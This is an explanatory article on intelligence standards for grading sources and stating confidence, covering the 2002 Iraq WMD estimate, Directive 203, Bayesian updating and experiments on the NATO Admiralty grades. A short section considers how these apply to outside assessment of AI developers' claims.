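# Intelligence-analysis standards for source reliability and analytic confidence, and their use in assessing AI

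## Judging claims from secret, partial or self-interested sources

Intelligence analysts make judgments about matters that somebody is trying to hide or that nobody can observe in full. They work from agents' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images and public documents. Some of this material is false, much of it is incomplete, and some comes from people who stand to gain if the reader believes it. Intelligence services have therefore written rules for grading sources, stating the probability of events, and reporting judgments when the evidence must stay secret. The best known are the Admiralty grades, a two-character rating that NATO uses for sources and their reports, and the American Intelligence Community Directives 203, on standards of analysis, and 206, on citing sources.

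People who assess artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty. Much of the evidence about what AI models can do, and how safe they are, comes from developers (the companies that train the models) or from governments with AI programmes of their own. The scientists, regulators and journalists who weigh this evidence mostly work without written rules like those intelligence analysts have.

### From source to decision

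A source is the person, document or instrument from which information comes. A raw report records what one source supplied on one occasion, such as an officer's cable after a meeting or the transcript of an intercepted call. A finished assessment contains what analysts conclude after weighing many raw reports against one another and against what they already believed. "Consumer" is the intelligence term for the person who must act on the assessment, such as a minister, commander or legislator.

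Errors can enter at any step from a source's statement to a public claim. Suppose a defector tells an officer that a certain factory makes nerve gas. The officer's cable may accurately record the conversation even if the defector's statement is false. An analyst who then writes that the factory "probably" makes nerve gas has added a judgment about the defector's honesty and access. A minister who tells parliament that the factory makes nerve gas has left out the analyst's uncertainty.

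In American practice, few people saw more than one or two of these steps. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) described how analysts at each agency read a daily electronic file of raw reports and drafted assessments from it. The manager who approved a draft often had not read the raw reports. If the drafter was a senior analyst, the manager often edited the text without checking its substance. The committee found on a number of occasions that one analyst's view could reach high officials, including the President, before any equally expert colleague had reviewed it.

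The most authoritative American intelligence assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' joint judgment on one question. It opens with its main conclusions, called key judgments. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, oversees the drafting. Experts from the agencies then debate the draft, and an agency that still disagrees may record its dissent in a footnote. Outside experts usually review the text before the heads of the agencies approve it.

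### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, with Congress about to debate military action against Iraq, four senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Work had begun by 12 September, and the agency heads approved the text on 1 October. The officers who manage estimates told the Senate committee's staff that they would ideally have about three months to produce one. To save time, they took language from earlier papers and skipped the outside review. The Council's vice chairman later defended skipping it, saying that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held a different view.

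In the estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agent, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They also thought it was developing unmanned aircraft, probably to deliver biological agents. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for these weapons, found nearly all of this to be wrong. One claim was partly right, as some Iraqi missiles did exceed the 150-kilometre range that the United Nations allowed. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments on Iraqi weapons. The main causes it gave were that the agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing what they had, and failed to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumption.

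The Senate committee had already shown how analysts came to state an assessment as fact. Most of what they knew about Iraq's weapons programmes dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. They knew that Iraq had once had active programmes, had lied about them to inspectors, and was now trying to import dual-use goods, which have civilian and weapons uses. They did not know whether Iraq had kept its old weapons or what it wanted the goods for. They thought it had kept the weapons and was making more, which the committee considered a reasonable assessment. But in the key judgments they wrote flatly that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons.

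The estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile rested on several such steps. Analysts treated the presence of a specific tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They inferred, largely from the truck, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then concluded, largely from that inference, that Iraq had renewed production and held as much as 500 tons of agent, much of it from the past year. The Senate Intelligence Committee called this "layering", meaning building one judgment on another without carrying the doubts forward. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of being right given the one before, all three hold only about a third of the time, and a reader who sees only the last step cannot know this.

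Analysts also treated evidence differently depending on whether it suggested that Iraq had weapons programmes. They tended to assume that sources who denied the programmes were lying or ill informed, and to value those who reported them. Most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons facilities came from a single informant, whom the agencies called Curveball. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a suspect vaccine institute, analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception and the inspectors' inexperience.

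The WMD Commission accepted that Iraq's record gave the agencies good reason to doubt that Saddam Hussein had abandoned his weapons. An estimate based openly on that record, it wrote, would still have been wrong but far more defensible. Instead, the agencies added secret reports that seemed to support their assumption but were nearly worthless. The Commission also rejected haste as an excuse, because the agencies had made most of the fundamental errors and passed them to policymakers well before the autumn of 2002.

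Neither inquiry found that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments, although the Commission thought that the climate discouraged scepticism. The Commission's mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence, which the Senate committee investigated later. A better estimate would not have prevented all of the Bush administration's inaccurate statements, because the committee found that some had no basis in the agencies' judgments, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

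### The 2004 Act and Directive 203

Long after the estimate had begun to fall apart, one of its main drafters told the WMD Commission that it still deserved an "A". The Commission presumed this meant that the estimate had met the agencies' own standards at the time, and it saw that as the problem. Congress had already acted before the Commission reported. In December 2004 it passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence over the 15 agencies. Section 1019, codified as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the Director to make a person or office responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. That person or office must regularly review what the agencies have produced and may not help produce any specific assessment.

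Congress specified that the reviews should establish whether analysts drew on all available intelligence, described the quality and reliability of their sources, expressed their uncertainty or confidence properly, kept the underlying intelligence separate from their own assumptions, and considered alternative explanations where appropriate. The Senate committee had faulted the Iraq estimate on most of these points five months earlier. Researchers at the National Intelligence University trace the mandate to both the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2002 estimate, in a paper that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released after a freedom of information request (ODNI, 2024).

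The Director's office implemented the mandate in Directive 203, dated 21 June 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later technical amendments. Its nine standards of analytic craft include the points Congress had listed on sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives.

Some scholars think the reform targeted the wrong people. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, review criticism that blames the failures of 2001 and 2002 mainly on policymakers and agency management. The political scientist Richard Betts had argued that the decision makers who receive the assessments usually make the most crucial mistakes in the best-known intelligence failures, and that new procedures for analysis bring marginal gains at best. Other critics object that analysts were already following most of the new rules. Marcoci and colleagues take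 no side on who was mainly to blame, but they note that even firm opponents of the reform concede that analysts have ample room for error. The Commission's findings partly support the critics. Rules for analysis can address bad reasoning and hidden assumptions, but they cannot supply information that nobody collected or bind a politician who goes beyond the assessment.

### How far a report should move a belief

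Readers of the 2002 estimate could not separate what the agencies had assumed beforehand from what the new reports added. Probability theory has a simple way of keeping the two apart. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability that a claim should have once new evidence has arrived. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

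**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival (here, that the claim is false) is true. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Here P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The formula follows from the ordinary version of Bayes' rule, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). The equation for "not H" has the same divisor, so dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence. This helps because P(E) is often hard to estimate directly.

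A claim that starts at 20% rises to 50% after a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, because the odds go from 1 to 4 to even. Of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. If a report appears for 40% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, it appears for 8 of each, so a claim with a report is as likely to be false as true. Rates of 80% and 20% would give 16 of each and the same 50%, because for a given starting probability the result depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

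The rule does not supply the starting probability. A reader who began at 5% would reach only about 17% on the same report. A second report justifies a second multiplication only to the extent that it adds information the first did not contain.

Applying the rule requires asking how probable the report would be if the claim were false, which is easy to forget. Iraq typically used front companies even for legitimate imports, as the Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out. The UN often refused permission, its procedure was slow, and hiding transactions made it easier for officials to take a cut. Yet analysts in 2002 argued that Iraq would have no reason to hide its purchases of dual-use goods if it wanted them for legitimate purposes. If Iraq was about as likely to hide its purchases without a weapons programme as with one, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and the secrecy should barely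 have changed the odds that it had a programme.

In most real cases the starting odds and the ratio are both judgments, and two careful people may choose different numbers for them. If they state the odds and the ratio separately, they can at least find out whether they disagree about the background or about the report.

### What an outsider can observe about AI

Published models are the most accessible evidence about AI. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run, test and alter it. Others let the public use a model only through a website or programming interface. Testers then see only inputs and outputs, and the company may change the model or its filters between tests. Either way, a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because better instructions or tools may bring it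 out.

AI developers often publish a system card with a major release, a document describing the model's test results and safety measures. Outsiders can check some of this against the public model, but they usually cannot repeat tests that the developer ran on an earlier version, with safeguards switched off, or with private questions. The developer also chose which tests to run and which results to publish.

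Some outside organisations, including government institutes, test models under agreements with the developer, sometimes before release. They may see versions that the public never does. These agreements can limit how long they have for testing and what they may publish.

Outsiders know much less about unreleased AI models than released ones. Developers use some unreleased models inside the company, and the public learns of them through company announcements, employees and leaks. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a common rough guide to its capability, but developers often keep the figure secret. Researchers then estimate it from the number and type of chips and the length of the training run, where they can learn these. Satellite images and building permits show where large data centres are, but not which model a company is training there. For state programmes,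 outsiders may find budgets, procurement notices, speeches and scientific papers, but military and intelligence work stays classified.

In AI assessment, the same organization also tends to handle several of the steps from source to decision. In a system card, the company that trained the model is the source, writes up the raw results, and draws the conclusions. It is also a consumer of the assessment, because it decides whether to release the model.

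An assessor of AI is therefore in a position similar to an intelligence analyst's. The people who know most control access to the evidence and have a stake in what others believe, and governments and companies must make decisions before the evidence is complete. It is an open question whether the two positions are similar enough for the analysts' rules to work for assessing AI.

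## Source reliability and information credibility in the Admiralty grades

The Admiralty grades, named after the department that ran the Royal Navy, give an intelligence report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. In 1939, British naval intelligence was receiving many reports from ships, agents and allied services. According to Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, its director wanted a way to show how far to trust each one without adding a long written caution. Grading the source and the information separately is similar to how Bayes' rule separates what was already known about a claim from the new evidence for it, though intelligence officers adopted the practice for practical reasons.

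Murstad and O'Connor explain in *Enhance Your Cyber Threat Intelligence with the Admiralty System* that a standard code also let the Admiralty compare reports of the same thing that arrived weeks or months apart. They date the system loosely to the early twentieth century. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) date its wide use in defence and security to the 1940s, which fits a wartime origin. NATO and the US Army later adopted the system.

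The letter stands for source reliability, meaning how far a source can be trusted in general, judged from its record, access, competence and motives. The number stands for information credibility, meaning how likely a particular report is to be true, judged from its content and other evidence.

### The two scales

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (AJP-2.1, 2016) gives each grade a short label but no definition. A standards catalogue lists that edition as inactive, so NATO may have changed the wording. An older NATO standardization agreement, STANAG 2511 of January 2003, defines each grade in a sentence or two. The tables below show the 2016 labels beside shortened versions of the 2003 definitions, taken from the text that Dragos posted on a research forum.

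| Letter | 2016 label | 2003 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source that users can depend on |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but with some doubt in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasionally used in the past; deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used in the past and unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used in the past and unworthy of any confidence |
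| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Not used in the past |

| Number | 2016 label | 2003 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely credible | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence not guaranteed, but earlier reports are good and numerous enough to make it likely |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a better grade, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
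| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or the target's established behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Positively contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with the target's established behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No known behaviour of the target to compare it with |

The labels are the same in both documents except for grade 1, which in 2003 was "Confirmed by other sources". An officer needed a second source to give a 1 under that definition, but under the 2016 label could give a 1 to a single sharp, uncorroborated photograph.

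The 2016 doctrine also applies the letter to a "collection capability", which can be a sensor or a person. NATO expects the officer to grade a sensor partly on its known accuracy, and to consider whether each source had access to what it reported.

Military users have given the same labels other meanings. *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation and their Applicability to Priority Intelligence*, by Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues, describes a data standard for exchanging military information in which "not usually reliable" (D) means accurate less than 70% of the time. A source that is right 60% of the time would get a D under that standard but not under the 2003 definition, which requires the source to be unreliable more often than not. The standard also defines credibility grades of 1, 2 and 3 as confirmation by three, two and one independent sources, whereas a 2 under the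 2003 definition means that not even one independent source can be guaranteed.

### Encoding and decoding

Assigning a grade is called encoding, and using it is called decoding. The encoder is often an officer close to the source, who chooses a letter based on the source's record and access, then chooses a number by comparing the content with other reports. The NATO agreement that Ulicny and colleagues examined requires a grade, where possible, for each item of information and not only for the report as a whole. NATO does not always require a written grade, but it expects analysts to make the same evaluation mentally.

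The person interpreting a rating such as "B2" is usually an analyst who has never met the source and must decide how much weight to give the report. The rating does not include the officer's reasons, and the doctrine has no formula for converting it into a probability. NATO combines the reliability and credibility ratings only by writing them side by side, so an analyst has no rule for choosing between a B3 report and a C2 report that contradict each other.

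Ulicny and colleagues sketch some rules that software might use to combine grades. If one source's report of a claim is graded B2 and a separate source's report of the same claim is graded B4, the software might grade the claim B3. If two sources make the same claim and both reports are graded A2, the software could raise both to A1. Ulicny and colleagues consider the full set of rules an open problem, and the A2 example shows why it is hard. Under the 2003 definition, an officer gives a 2 when the report's independence is in doubt. Two A2 reports may therefore repeat the same rumour, so somebody must trace their origins before either is raised to A1.

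### Three invented reports

Suppose an intelligence service is monitoring a foreign government's AI laboratory. Earlier reports and satellite images indicate that the laboratory has one data centre and is expanding it. Three new reports arrive, and an officer grades them by the 2003 definitions.

A customs official reports that 2,000 AI chips reached the laboratory last month. He has reported on shipments for years and has usually been right, so the officer grading the report gives him a B for reliability. Several earlier reports describe similar shipments, but they and the official may all have relied on one freight company's records. The officer therefore can't give the information a 1, which requires confirmation by independent sources. The earlier reports are detailed and fit the satellite images, so the officer chooses a 2, and the report goes out as B2.

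An agent in the finance ministry reports that the government has closed the laboratory and is selling its chips. The service has not caught him in an error in twelve years, and he sees the laboratory's budget, so the officer grades him A. But a satellite image from the week before shows builders at work, and every other report on file describes expansion, so the officer grades the content 5. The analyst who reads the A5 report has to consider whether a good agent has made a mistake, whether somebody has deliberately given him a false story, or whether the government changed its mind a few days ago.

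A stranger writes to an embassy claiming that a laboratory has opened a second data centre in a certain town and that it will train a model there to guide missiles. The service has never dealt with the writer, so the officer grades the source F for both claims. The service also has an intercepted call in which the laboratory's managers arrange to move staff to a new site in that town. Once the officer is certain that the writer was not on the call and did not learn of the site from someone who was, the officer rates the data centre claim F1. The service has no information about military work at the laboratory, so the officer rates the missile claim F6.

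### Unknown is different from bad

An F means that a source has no record, and a 6 means that there is nothing to compare the report with. Both are easily mistaken for the worst grades because they come last on their scales, after E ("unreliable") and 5 ("improbable"). An E means that the source has a bad record, and a 5 means that there is evidence against the report. NATO's 2003 text encourages the mistake by reserving the 6 for cases where an officer cannot accurately use a "higher rating". An analyst who filters out every source graded below C would discard confirmed reports from sources with no record, along with the inventions of known liars.

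Practitioners also use a 6 for information that nobody has checked yet, as Murstad and O'Connor do. This differs from information that cannot be checked, because an unchecked report may be regraded as a 2 the next day. The 2003 definitions also leave a gap among the letters. Suppose a source has sent ten reports, none of which anyone could verify. The source does not meet the definition of F because it has been used before, but its record does not support any other letter.

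Ulicny and colleagues object to giving every new source the same grade, F. People routinely form rough opinions of strangers from indirect signs, such as a person's job or how they came to know something, but an engineer with a pass to the building and an anonymous forum account would both get an F. The authors suspect that the system's designers assumed a fairly small set of known sources, with a few newcomers. If most information now comes from new sources, most of it will be graded F, and an analyst can infer nothing from a set of F6 reports.

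### One letter for many topics

The letters A to E depend mainly on a source's past reports, and a single letter covers all of them. Suppose a source has sent 40 reports on shipping, of which 38 were true, and ten on politics, of which four were true. In total, 42 of 50 reports were true, or 84%, and the source might get a B. That letter understates the source's reliability on shipping (95%) and overstates it on politics (40%). Murstad and O'Connor therefore advise analysts to reassess a source for each topic. This makes the record more relevant but shorter, and ten reports on politics are weak evidence of whether the eleventh will be true.

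The reports also differ in importance. Ulicny and colleagues compare a source who correctly reports that a man is in a café with one who correctly reports that an army is preparing to invade. On those reports alone, the two have equally good records. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, points out that an adversary can exploit this by supplying many true but unimportant reports through one source, then adding a single damaging lie.

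A source can earn a good record with reports that carry no information. If a guard reports every day that nothing has changed at a naval base, and something changes there on one day in 50, he is right 98% of the time and would probably earn an A for reliability. But he would send the same message whether or not the fleet had sailed, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief.

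For second-hand information, it is also unclear whose reliability the letter describes, since an agent may accurately repeat what an unreliable friend told him. Tucker proposes tracing the information through each link from its origin and multiplying the reliabilities. If the friend passes on 50% of the original information intact and the agent passes on 90% of what he hears, the result is 45%, and an officer who grades only the agent would miss most of the loss.

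### Truth, expectation and corroboration in one number

The words "probably true" and "improbable" suggest that the number is a rough probability. According to Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, older US Army doctrine defined it as the probability that a reported fact was true given all other available information. But the 2003 definitions use different tests for different grades. A 1 depends on a separate source, a 2 on the quantity and quality of earlier reports, and grades 3 to 5 on whether the report fits what the service already believes about the target.

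These tests can conflict. Samet asks what to do when a few sources confirm each other's account of something highly improbable. The confirmation calls for a 1, but the conflict with earlier reports calls for a 5. The definitions do not rank one test above the other, so one careful officer could grade the report 1 and another could grade it 5.

A true report of a surprising event will usually get a poor credibility grade when it first arrives. Tucker cites Israeli intelligence analysts who ignored human sources' warnings in 1973 that Egypt planned to attack. Under the 2003 definitions, a warning that conflicted with what the analysts expected of Egypt would have received a 4 or 5, as would a 2002 report that Iraq had no weapons programmes. Such reports would also change decisions most if they were true. A poor grade can be a reasonable starting point for them, since most reports that contradict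 a well-supported picture are wrong. But it does harm when an analyst reads "improbable" as a finding about the report itself, because the grade only reflects what the service believed before the report arrived.

The mixture can also lead analysts to count the same evidence twice. Suppose earlier reports have convinced an analyst that a shipment probably took place, and a new report of it comes from someone who is only guessing. An officer grades the new report 2 because of the earlier ones. If the analyst reads the 2 as fresh support, the earlier reports raise the analyst's confidence a second time, even though the guess adds no evidence.

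Tucker traces the confusion to the definitions, which combine two things. One is how well a claim fits earlier reporting, which is part of its starting probability. The other is agreement from a further independent source, which is new evidence and should change that probability afterwards. Deciding what counts as independent is hard, but even when that is clear, a reader cannot tell from a single number which of the two an officer had in mind.

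The number also depends on who assigns it. As Ulicny and colleagues note, officers in different places hold different files of earlier reports. An officer who has seen an earlier report that contradicts a new one may give the new one a 5, while an officer who hasn't seen it may give a 3.

### Whether the source should affect the number

NATO instructs officers to rate a source's reliability and a report's credibility without letting either rating influence the other. This conflicts with Bayes' rule if the credibility number is supposed to express how likely the report is to be true, because the source's record is part of the evidence about whether it is true.

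The finance ministry agent's report shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the service thought there was a 5% chance that the laboratory had closed, and that this agent would report a closure in 90% of cases where it had happened and in 1% of cases where it had not. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the report raises the odds from 1:19 to about 4.7:1, and the probability to about 83%. Now suppose the same report came from a careless source who would report a closure in 50% of cases where it had happened and in 25% of cases where it had not. The ratio is 2, and the probability rises only to about 10%. An officer who follows the rule must give both reports a 5, "improbable", though that description fits only the careless source's report.

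The rule makes better sense if the number expresses only the starting probability, before anyone considers the source. Tucker reads the code this way, with credibility as the starting probability and reliability as the probability of the testimony given the hypothesis. He accepts assessing the two separately but objects that the analysts stop there. Unless someone combines the two values, nobody can tell how probable the claim is or compare it with a rival claim.

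Tucker's reading would improve the system, but it does not match NATO's 2003 definitions, which base the letters on how often a source's past reports proved true. Tucker's compares how probable a report would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The guard at the naval base has an excellent record by NATO's measure but is uninformative by Tucker's. An A or a B therefore does not give an analyst a likelihood ratio, and someone still has to ask how the source would have behaved if the claim were false.

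The main argument for separate grades is that trust in a source can make a weak report seem credible. If an officer gives only one overall grade, respect for the source may hide the fact that nothing else supports the claim. A grade of A5 makes the problem visible. Tucker argues that some intelligence failures, including the reports of Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories, happened because analysts believed trusted sources about implausible things. The Iraq example is weak support for separate grades, because analysts in 2002 expected Iraq to have such weapons and would probably have graded the information as credible too. Separate grades protect against excessive trust in a source only when the service's other beliefs are sound.

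Separate grading also suits the way services divide their work. The officer who handles an agent knows the agent's history and can grade his reliability, while an analyst at headquarters has the other reports and can grade the information's credibility. If the service later discovers that the agent was a fraud, it can change the letter on all his reports without reconsidering what each one contained, although it must also recheck any other report that earned a 1 because he seemed to confirm it. An analyst can still combine the two grades in the final judgment, as Bayes' rule requires.

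Samet proposed replacing both grades with a single numerical probability that a report is true, based on all the available information, including the source's record. That would remove the conflict with Bayes' rule and spare the analyst from decoding two characters. It would also discard information that a service needs to decide what to do next. Suppose an analyst put both the finance ministry agent's report and the stranger's claim about the second data centre at 80%. The service should ask the agent how he learned of the closure and order a new satellite image. It should also find out who wrote the stranger's letter, because the claim about missiles still rests on that person's word alone.

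## How people apply the Admiralty grades in experiments

The Admiralty grades work only if different officers grade the same report in roughly the same way and readers take each grade to mean roughly the same thing. The US Army began testing both conditions in the 1960s, while developing a computer system to handle intelligence reports on the battlefield.

### Assigning grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades that officers gave during a field exercise with the new system. According to Samet's summary of their results, fewer than half of the reports were graded. Among those that were, 87% of the ratings were matched pairs, in which the letter and the number hold the same place on their scales (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone made up 74% of all ratings.

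Some of this matching may have occurred even if officers judged the source and the report separately. Reliable sources tend to send true reports, and many reports in an exercise probably come from friendly units. B and 2 were also so common that they would often have coincided by chance. If officers had given a B to 80% of sources and a 2 to 80% of reports, with no connection between the two choices, 64% of the ratings would have been B2.

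But the definitions should also produce many mismatched pairs. A dependable patrol that reports something nobody has seen before should often get a 6 for credibility, because there is nothing to compare its report with. Mismatched pairs made up only 13% of the ratings, so many officers probably graded the source and then gave the report the equivalent number.

In a follow-up, Baker and Mace asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports. The officers' ratings differed from the instructors' in about 15% of cases for reliability and 49% for credibility, which the army then called "accuracy". The researchers also gave officers a flow diagram that led them to a grade through a series of simple questions, but it did not improve their ratings. A diagram helps people follow a complicated procedure, but it does little to settle disagreements about whether a report "conflicts" with earlier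 ones, which the definitions leave to the officers' judgment. Some of the differences in credibility ratings may therefore arise because the definitions allow more than one reasonable answer.

Officers do not seem to notice that credibility is harder to grade than reliability. When Samet later asked 37 army captains which was usually easier to rate, 18 chose the source's reliability and 19 the information's accuracy.

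The U.S. Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980) summarises an experiment by Miron, Patten and Halpin on what officers judge when they grade a report. In it, 21 trained and 34 untrained intelligence personnel each evaluated 40 reports on 50 scales, including the two official ones. The researchers looked for scales on which answers rose and fell together. Participants did not distinguish reliability from accuracy. Their answers instead reflected three qualities, which the researchers tentatively called accuracy, relevance and directness.

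Halpin, Moses and Johnson repeated the exercise with two groups of 28 captains. One group read messages from the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive of December 1944, and the other read messages from an invented conflict. Both groups' evaluations depended mainly on whether a message seemed true and whether it seemed relevant, important or threatening. Officers therefore judge a report's quality partly by how much it matters, which neither Admiralty scale is meant to measure.

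### What 37 captains thought the grades meant

Samet tested how officers read the grades. His subjects had nearly finished the army's career course for intelligence officers, and 21 of them had already used the grades at work. They completed the same set of written tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day and gave the probability of an attack for each combination of letter and number the report could be graded with. Samet left out F and 6 because they express no judgment. The table shows the average answers as percentages.

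| Credibility | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| 2 | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| 3 | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| 4 | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| 5 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The credibility number mattered about twice as much as the reliability letter. Moving down one step in credibility lowered the average probability by about 15 points, and moving down one step in reliability lowered it by about 7. The captains gave C2 reports an average probability of 74% and B3 reports 67%, so on average they would have believed the C2 if the two had contradicted each other.

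Individual answers varied widely around these averages. For the typical combination, the highest and lowest answers were about 45 points apart. A1 had the narrowest range, from 88% to 100%. E1 had the widest, from about 35% to 100%, so with the same grade, one captain was certain of the attack and another thought it unlikely. When Samet asked about single grades, the answers for both "fairly reliable" (C) and "possibly true" (3) ran from 40% to 80%, a sixfold difference in odds. An officer who grades a report C3 therefore cannot know how the reader will interpret it.

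The captains agreed much better on the order of the grades. Samet ranked each captain's 25 answers, and the average correlation between pairs of captains was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. The grades may therefore be good enough for deciding which report to read first, but they give a commander a poor basis for judging whether the chance of an attack is high enough to move the camp.

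In another task, captains saw only one of a report's two grades and estimated how likely each possible value of the other was. Ten of the 37 treated the letter and number as independent, as the army's manual required, and gave each of the six possible grades a one-in-six chance. The other 27 expected the grades to match, so when they were told that a source was a C, they thought a 3 was most likely.

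Those ten captains were following the manual, but their answers would have been far off in the field exercise, where a B nearly always came with a 2. They also went further than the manual, because some numbers can be much more common than others even if the number does not depend on the source's letter. Asked directly, 24 of the 37 said that they could not truly judge reliability and accuracy independently.

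### When the letter and the number disagree

A5 and E1 are harder to interpret than A1 and E5 because their letter and number conflict, and the reader must decide how the two relate. An A5 report may be likely or improbable, depending on whether the 5 already reflects the source's record. The ministry agent's A5 report that a laboratory had closed had an 83% chance of being true, on the figures assumed for him, while the captains' average for A5 was 38%.

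The captains gave E1 75%, against 96% for A1. The gap should be small if other sources have confirmed the report, as the older definition of a 1 required, because belief in it should then rest mainly on those sources. The captains may have doubted that the confirmation was independent, which they could not tell from the grade because it does not identify the confirming sources or their reliability letters.

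Mismatched grades are the reason for having two scales, but officers produce so few of them that analysts get little practice in reading them.

Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) tested whether mismatched grades also make readers' judgments less consistent. Across two experiments, they asked 57 people how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, then asked again about the same grade. The two answers were closer together for matched grades such as A1 and E5 than for mismatched grades such as A5 and E1. Mandel and colleagues concluded that people struggle to combine conflicting signals.

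Three of the same researchers joined Megan Kelly in a larger study that cast doubt on that result. Kelly and colleagues point out that the 2023 scoring method tended to record smaller errors when a person's two answers were near the ends of the scale. People's answers for A1 and E5 are near the ends, so these grades would have looked more consistent in any case. The new study's scoring method slightly penalises extreme answers instead.

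Kelly's team recruited 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six combinations of letter and number. Everyone saw A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus two half-matched grades, either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one on trustworthiness.

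Under the new scoring, the half-matched grades produced the most consistent answers in both groups. Among the analysts, the fully matched grades produced the least consistent answers. The gap between half-matched and fully matched grades was 0.65 standard deviations, a moderate difference. When the team rescored the 2023 data the same way, the half-matched grades again produced the most consistent answers.

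This does not show that matched grades confuse people, because a method that penalises extreme answers puts A1 and E5 at a disadvantage, just as the old method favoured them. The fairest comparison in the 2023 data is between C3 and the two fully mismatched grades, because all three tend to draw answers near the middle of the scale. The average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. This fits the original idea, but only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

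Kelly and colleagues found clearer results on how people weigh the two characters. They measured effect size with generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that goes with each factor. It was 0.51 for source reliability and 0.48 for information credibility among the analysts, and 0.27 and 0.26 among the public. Both groups therefore gave the letter and the number nearly equal weight overall, although the public's answers varied more for other reasons.

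The relative weight people gave to the source's reliability and the information's credibility depended on the question. When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts favoured the better source in every comparison, rating A5 above E1, A3 above C1 and C5 above E3. The public did so in two of the three. When asked how accurate the information was, analysts rated E1 about a quarter of a standard deviation above A5 and showed no clear preference in the other two pairs. For informativeness and likelihood of use, neither the letter nor the number clearly had more influence. A supervisor who asks whether an analyst trusts a report may therefore get a different answer from one who asks whether it is true.

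Samet's captains, by contrast, relied much more on the number. Kelly's team suggests this is because Samet described a plausible attack and asked how likely it was, whereas they showed participants only the grades. The label for a 1 may also have mattered. Samet's captains read "confirmed by other sources", which gives a reason to believe a report whoever sent it, while Kelly's participants read "completely credible", which gives no reason and seems odd next to "unreliable".

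### Proposed replacements

Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single probability. To help manage intelligence collection, he would still have kept a running record of each source's reliability, perhaps separately for different kinds of information. This partly answers the objection that a single number discards information an intelligence service needs about its sources, but the analyst reading the report would still see only the number.

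Replacing "possibly true" with a number would remove disagreement about what the phrase means, but it would not improve the officer's judgment. Samet therefore wrote that officers would have to be trained until about 70% of the reports they rated at 70% turned out to be true. He suggested giving them regular feedback and comparing the new system with the old one in the laboratory and the field before adopting it. Among his captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it.

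A more modest change would be to keep the grades and print a range of probabilities beside each. About half of the captains (18 of 37) said that a new scale should use both words and numbers. The ranges would have to be narrow to be useful. In the data standard, a "not usually reliable" source is less than 70% accurate. That range would hardly have narrowed the captains' answers for the label, which already ran from 15% to 70%. Ranges would also be misleading if officers kept giving most reports a B2, because the figures would make careless grades look precise.

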